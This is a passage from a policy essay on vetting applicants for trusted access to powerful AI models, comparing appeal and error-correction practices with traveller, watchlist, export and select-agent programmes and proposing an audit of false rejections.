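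The compute proposal would avoid much of that last problem, because it covers only customers who use more than a set amount of computing power. If a thorough check costs $5,000, it adds 0.05% to the bill of a company that spends $10 million on training a model. The same check would use up 25 months of fees from a freelance security tester who pays $200 a month. Finance is a better precedent for vetting companies that train large models than for vetting individuals who want to use them.

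### What a rejected applicant can do

The US trusted traveller programmes may be the closest older parallel to trusted access. They give vetted people a faster route through airports and borders, and a rejected applicant can still travel normally, much as a rejected AI user can still use the ordinary model.

GAO's *Trusted Traveler Programs* (2024) covers October 2019 to March 2023. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, approved more than 99% of applications to its PreCheck programme. Of the applicants it initially found ineligible, 2,238 asked it to correct their record, and 75% succeeded. TSA took about ten days on average to decide these requests. TSA's sources sometimes show an arrest but not that a judge later dismissed the case, so applicants can correct the record with a court document.

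Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which runs four similar programmes, denied about 183,000 applicants, or 2.4%, and revoked about 68,000 memberships. Its Ombudsman reviewed 76,183 requests for reconsideration and granted 39%, although some of these travellers got only a new interview. The successful requests equal about 12% of all denials and revocations, because most people never asked for reconsideration. Some may not have known what to challenge, since CBP's letters could give a reason as brief as "criminality", and in 2018 the agency accidentally deleted the instructions for finding out more.

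TSA only corrects records, so a reversal there shows that the agency had wrong or incomplete facts. The CBP Ombudsman can also admit someone who committed an offence decades ago and now seems low-risk, so a reversal there doesn't always show a mistake. Nobody can make a similar exception for a scientist barred by the select agent law.

Applicants have a harder time when the evidence is secret. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) reviewed Americans' complaints to the traveller redress programme between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289 of roughly 20,000 concerned the terrorist watchlist. In 21 of these cases, officials had confused the traveller with someone on the list. The other 268 people were on it, and the government removed 88 and moved nine to a less restrictive category. Just Security notes that the removals may reflect new information as well as old errors. It also reports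 that 40% of people initially flagged as possible matches turn out not to be on the list.

The government generally won't confirm whether someone is on the watchlist. People on the No Fly List can ask for confirmation and, where possible, reasons, but this process is slow. Nine people asked during the period GAO studied, and eight of their cases were still open when it ended. GAO (2014) found that appeals in the redress programme took about 276 days on average in fiscal years 2011 to 2013.

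Other systems vary in how much an applicant learns and who hears the complaint. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally warns an exporter that it intends to deny a licence and allows 20 days for a reply. The exporter can appeal a denial to the official who heads BIS. A refused US visa applicant usually learns which section of the law the officer applied, but their only recourse is to apply again. UK bank customers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body whose decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it.

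For select agents, eCFR's *§ 73.20 Administrative review* sends appeals to the health secretary. The agriculture department's parallel rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 121.20*, gives individuals 180 days to appeal and makes the department's decision final. A laboratory can also deny a cleared scientist access to the most dangerous agents, but the Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* only suggests that laboratories consider an appeal process for those decisions.

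The table sets these systems beside the AI programmes' own rules. A dash means that the rules and reports give no figure.

| Decision | Reasons given | Who hears a challenge | Time taken | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK bank closes an account | Specific explanation for newer accounts, with exceptions | The bank, then an independent ombudsman | Normally up to eight weeks at the bank | – |
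| US visa refusal | Section of the law | Nobody; the applicant can reapply | – | – |
| TSA PreCheck | Letter, with details on request | TSA | About 10 days | 75% of initial denials challenged |
| CBP traveller programmes | Often a broad category | Ombudsman inside CBP | – | 39% of requests |
| US terrorist watchlist | Usually none | Government agencies | About 276 days for appeals in 2011–13 | 41% of complaints about the list |
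| US export licence | Notice before denial | Head of BIS | – | – |
| Select agent clearance | – | The department that decided | – | None of 4 in 2024 |
| Daybreak | No details of failed checks | Nobody; some applicants can retry | – | – |
| Cyber Verification Program | None promised | Nobody; the applicant can reapply after seven days | Two-day target for Defense | – |
| GPT‑Rosalind | Decision notice | As the notice directs, or Support | – | – |

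The 41% for the watchlist includes mistaken identities as well as removals and downgrades. Like the other percentages, it covers only people who complained, so these figures can't be used to rank the systems by accuracy.

None of the three AI programmes promises a hearing by someone outside the company. Anthropic has an appeal form for people whose accounts it bans and a help form for failed identity checks, but the only recourse its programme rules give a rejected applicant is to reapply. Reapplying may work well for someone who forgot a document, since Anthropic now aims to decide Defense applications in two days, down from an earlier target of seven business days. But it does little for someone whose reviewer misjudged a complete set of documents.

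### Partial and supervised access

A developer can give a doubtful applicant part of the access they asked for. If an organisation applies for a higher tier and qualifies for a lower one, Anthropic already lets it use the lower tier while the review continues. OpenAI similarly pairs the lower Discovery tier of GPT‑Rosalind with closer monitoring.

To grade access in this way, the developer has to sort requests by danger. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) proposes three categories for biology and applies them to 542 test questions written by fifteen experts. Under this proposal, a model should answer 144 of the questions for anyone, because they cover harmless or widely known biology. It should answer another 149, on dual-use research such as general methods for engineering viruses, only for verified researchers. The remaining 249 concern the worst dangers, such as how to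 get live high-risk pathogens, and the model should answer them only for specially vetted biosecurity experts.

Under this scheme, a wrongly rejected virologist would lose the dual-use answers but still get help with ordinary biology. However, Marshall and colleagues built a test for models and didn't run a trial with scientists. Partial access is also not enough for people whose work needs the withheld part. For example, a penetration tester with Daybreak Blue still gets almost no help with advanced test attacks.

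A developer could instead give applicants it is unsure about the full model in a computer environment it hosts. It would store every request and allow connections only to systems that the applicant has shown they control. Pathogen laboratories have a similar but more limited arrangement. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, a person without clearance can enter a registered area under escort if they can never get hold of the pathogen, which lets them repair a freezer, for example, but not do the research.

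The provisional approvals of 2003 are a closer precedent for supervised access to AI, although they went to people still waiting for the FBI to finish its checks, and none of them had been rejected. According to the Federal Register, the approvals covered only applicants whose complete information had reached the government by 12 November. Supervised access to AI would also exclude firms that can't let a developer store their clients' data.

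### Other ways to earn trust

Experts in a field may know a small firm that a developer's reviewers don't recognize. Anthropic uses the experts' knowledge by accepting certain memberships and accreditations as evidence for Red Team access. One is full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, whose existing members sponsor new ones. Another is accreditation by CREST, which assesses security testing firms.

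A developer could extend this to individuals by letting two approved users vouch for a colleague, and suspending both if they lied. The developer would have to contact the two users directly, since Larry Wayne Harris showed in 1995 how easily an applicant can forge a letterhead. Vouching works badly for people without connections. A capable researcher in Dakar may not know anyone with access, and this is the kind of applicant the remedy is meant to help.

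A regional verification body, like the regional authorities in Wybitul's proposal, could check such a researcher in person, in their own language and against local records. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that national AI safety institutes run access tiers and that an international body publish the criteria and the evidence each tier requires. The Financial Action Task Force's regional partners show that regional bodies can apply shared standards, but they evaluate governments rather than certify individuals.

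An official at one of these bodies could sell certificates, or a government could order the body to approve its spies. The body would also hold a list of local people who want powerful security tools, and that list could endanger a researcher who investigates the government's surveillance. Developers would need to audit each body and offer another way to get access for people who have good reason to avoid it.

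Accepting other documents is simpler. Anthropic lets a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation apply for Red Team access if it has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and recent evidence of client work. This route still excludes firms in their first year.

Identity checks need alternatives too. Anthropic accepts physical passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries, but no digital IDs or temporary paper ones. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi described failing OpenAI's check about ten times with a Saudi ID card and passport, although OpenAI lists Saudi Arabia as a supported country. A video call with a trained examiner might have settled the case, but it would cost more per applicant.

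In the earlier example, the holder wrongly rejected 200 of 1,000 legitimate applicants because they couldn't supply an independent record. If 150 of them could prove their work with a client reference or a certificate instead, the false rejection rate would fall from 20% to 5%. TSA's corrections suggest that extra documents can settle many cases. But each additional type of document gives forgers another option, so reviewers should be able to confirm each document with its issuer.

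### Appeals and published errors

An independent appeal would send the whole file to someone who didn't make the original decision and who could order the developer to approve the applicant. Developers could jointly pay for a panel whose members no single company could dismiss. The CBP Ombudsman's record suggests that a second look changes many decisions, even when the reviewer works for the same agency.

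Appeals need to be especially fast for AI because open-weight models are only months behind in cybersecurity. An appeal as slow as the US traveller appeals would often end after an equally capable model had become available to everyone. A panel would also need the power to judge risk for itself. If it could only check whether the developer followed its own rules, it couldn't help a harmless applicant whom those rules exclude.

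Most rejected applicants will never appeal, so developers also need to look for mistakes themselves and publish what they find. Outside audits have led to improvements. For example, waits for Visas Mantis checks fell after GAO measured them. The UK publishes export licensing decisions by country, and the Federal Select Agent Program publishes the legal grounds for each year's restrictions on people.

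None of these publications gives a false rejection rate by country and type of institution. Publishing only refusal rates could do harm, because a developer could lower its own rate by discouraging weak applicants from applying.

### An audit that a developer could run

The best place to start is a defensive cybersecurity tier, such as Daybreak Blue or Anthropic's Defense access, which probably has many applicants and where a single mistake is unlikely to be catastrophic. An outside auditor would choose the sample and control the results. Suppose the programme receives 20,000 applications in six months and rejects 4,000.

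1. The auditor sorts the rejected applicants into five groups: large institutions in rich countries, small institutions in rich countries, large institutions elsewhere, small institutions elsewhere, and individuals without an institution.
2. The auditor draws 200 rejected files at random from each group and mixes in 500 approved ones, so that reviewers can't assume that a file was rejected.
3. Two new reviewers read each file separately, without seeing the original decision or the applicant's name, country and employer. They accept the applicant, reject them, or name the document that would settle the case.
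4. The reviewers then see the country and employer and decide again. If they now reject more applicants from one group, those two facts are the reason.
5. The developer offers 90 days of monitored access to rejected applicants whom both reviewers would accept, if they match no sanctions list and have no record of misuse.
6. The auditor compares their conduct with that of ordinary approved users under the same monitoring.

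Hiding an applicant's country from reviewers won't always work, because a certificate or writing style can reveal it. The auditor should therefore ask reviewers to guess the country, and then report how often they guess correctly.

Suppose the second team of reviewers, using the same information, would accept 300 of the 1,000 rejected applicants. Ignoring the adjustment for the groups' different sizes, that implies they would reverse about 1,200 of the 4,000 rejections. If only 20 of the 20,000 applicants were malicious, the programme's false rejection rate is about 20%, because nearly everyone it rejected was harmless. About six percentage points of that come from decisions the second team would reverse, and the other 14 from decisions it would uphold. Better reviewing could fix the first problem, while the second calls for other documents, vouching or supervised access.

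With 200 files per group, the auditor could detect a difference between groups if reviewers would reverse 45% of the rejections in one and 30% in the other. A difference between 33% and 30% could easily be due to chance.

If all 300 accepted applicants took the monitored access and none misused it, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that the misuse rate in such a group is below 1%. That would put the group below the refusal threshold in the earlier example, where one misuse does 100 times as much harm as a legitimate user does good. The same evidence would be far too weak for a model that could help start a pandemic. Some attackers might also behave well for 90 days.

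The trial would create a security risk. If the original reviewers stopped 18 of the 20 malicious applicants, the sample would contain four or five of those 18. If the new reviewers stopped nine in ten of these, the trial would admit an average of 0.45 attackers, in addition to the two already approved. The developer could reduce this risk by keeping trial users away from its newest models and ending access at the first clear sign of misuse. At an hour per file and $60 an hour for each reviewer, the second review would cost about $180,000, and the monitoring would cost more.

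Applicants would lose some privacy because more people would read their files and the developer would have to keep rejected applications for longer. Anyone who stole the audit records would learn who had sought powerful security tools and what they were working on. Anthropic promises to use verification data only to confirm who people are, so using it to compare errors by country would need new terms or separate consent. The auditor could limit the danger by working on copies without names, deleting them at the end, and merging groups of fewer than 50 applicants before publishing results.

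### What impostors would learn

Supporters of strict vetting reply that transparency helps impostors. An attacker who learns why one application failed can fix the next one, and a table of approval rates shows which kind of institution to imitate. Governments make the same argument. According to GAO, US officials fear that confirming that someone is on the watchlist would reveal how investigators found them and give them a chance to destroy evidence. CBP can't tell a traveller that it knows about their link to a drug smuggler.

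The argument for secrecy is strong for explanations of this kind, but secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. PCLOB's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Terrorist Watchlist Report* (2025), from the US government's privacy watchdog, acknowledges that people struggle to contest a listing when they can't see the classified information behind it. Many of the figures from the proposed audit would be of very little use to an attacker.

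| Disclosure | Use to an impostor | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting times, including open cases | Almost none | Publish |
| Share of rejections that a second review would reverse, by group | Little | Publish |
| Misuse among trial users, as a total | Almost none | Publish |
| Applications, refusals and unfinished applications, by group | Could suggest a cover story | Publish after six months, in broad groups |
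| Accepted types of document | Some, but Anthropic already publishes them | Publish |
| Warning signs and monitoring rules | A great deal | Show only to the auditor and the appeal panel |

Individual explanations can follow a similar rule. A developer can safely tell an applicant that their passport has expired or that it couldn't find their company's registration number, because the applicant supplied those facts. The developer shouldn't reveal that the company shares an address with a known front for a foreign intelligence service. The appeal panel could see that evidence and test it on the applicant's behalf.

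A developer can also tell people when it has confused them with someone else. US travellers who have been misidentified can get a redress number to enter when they buy a ticket, which helps prevent the same mistake.
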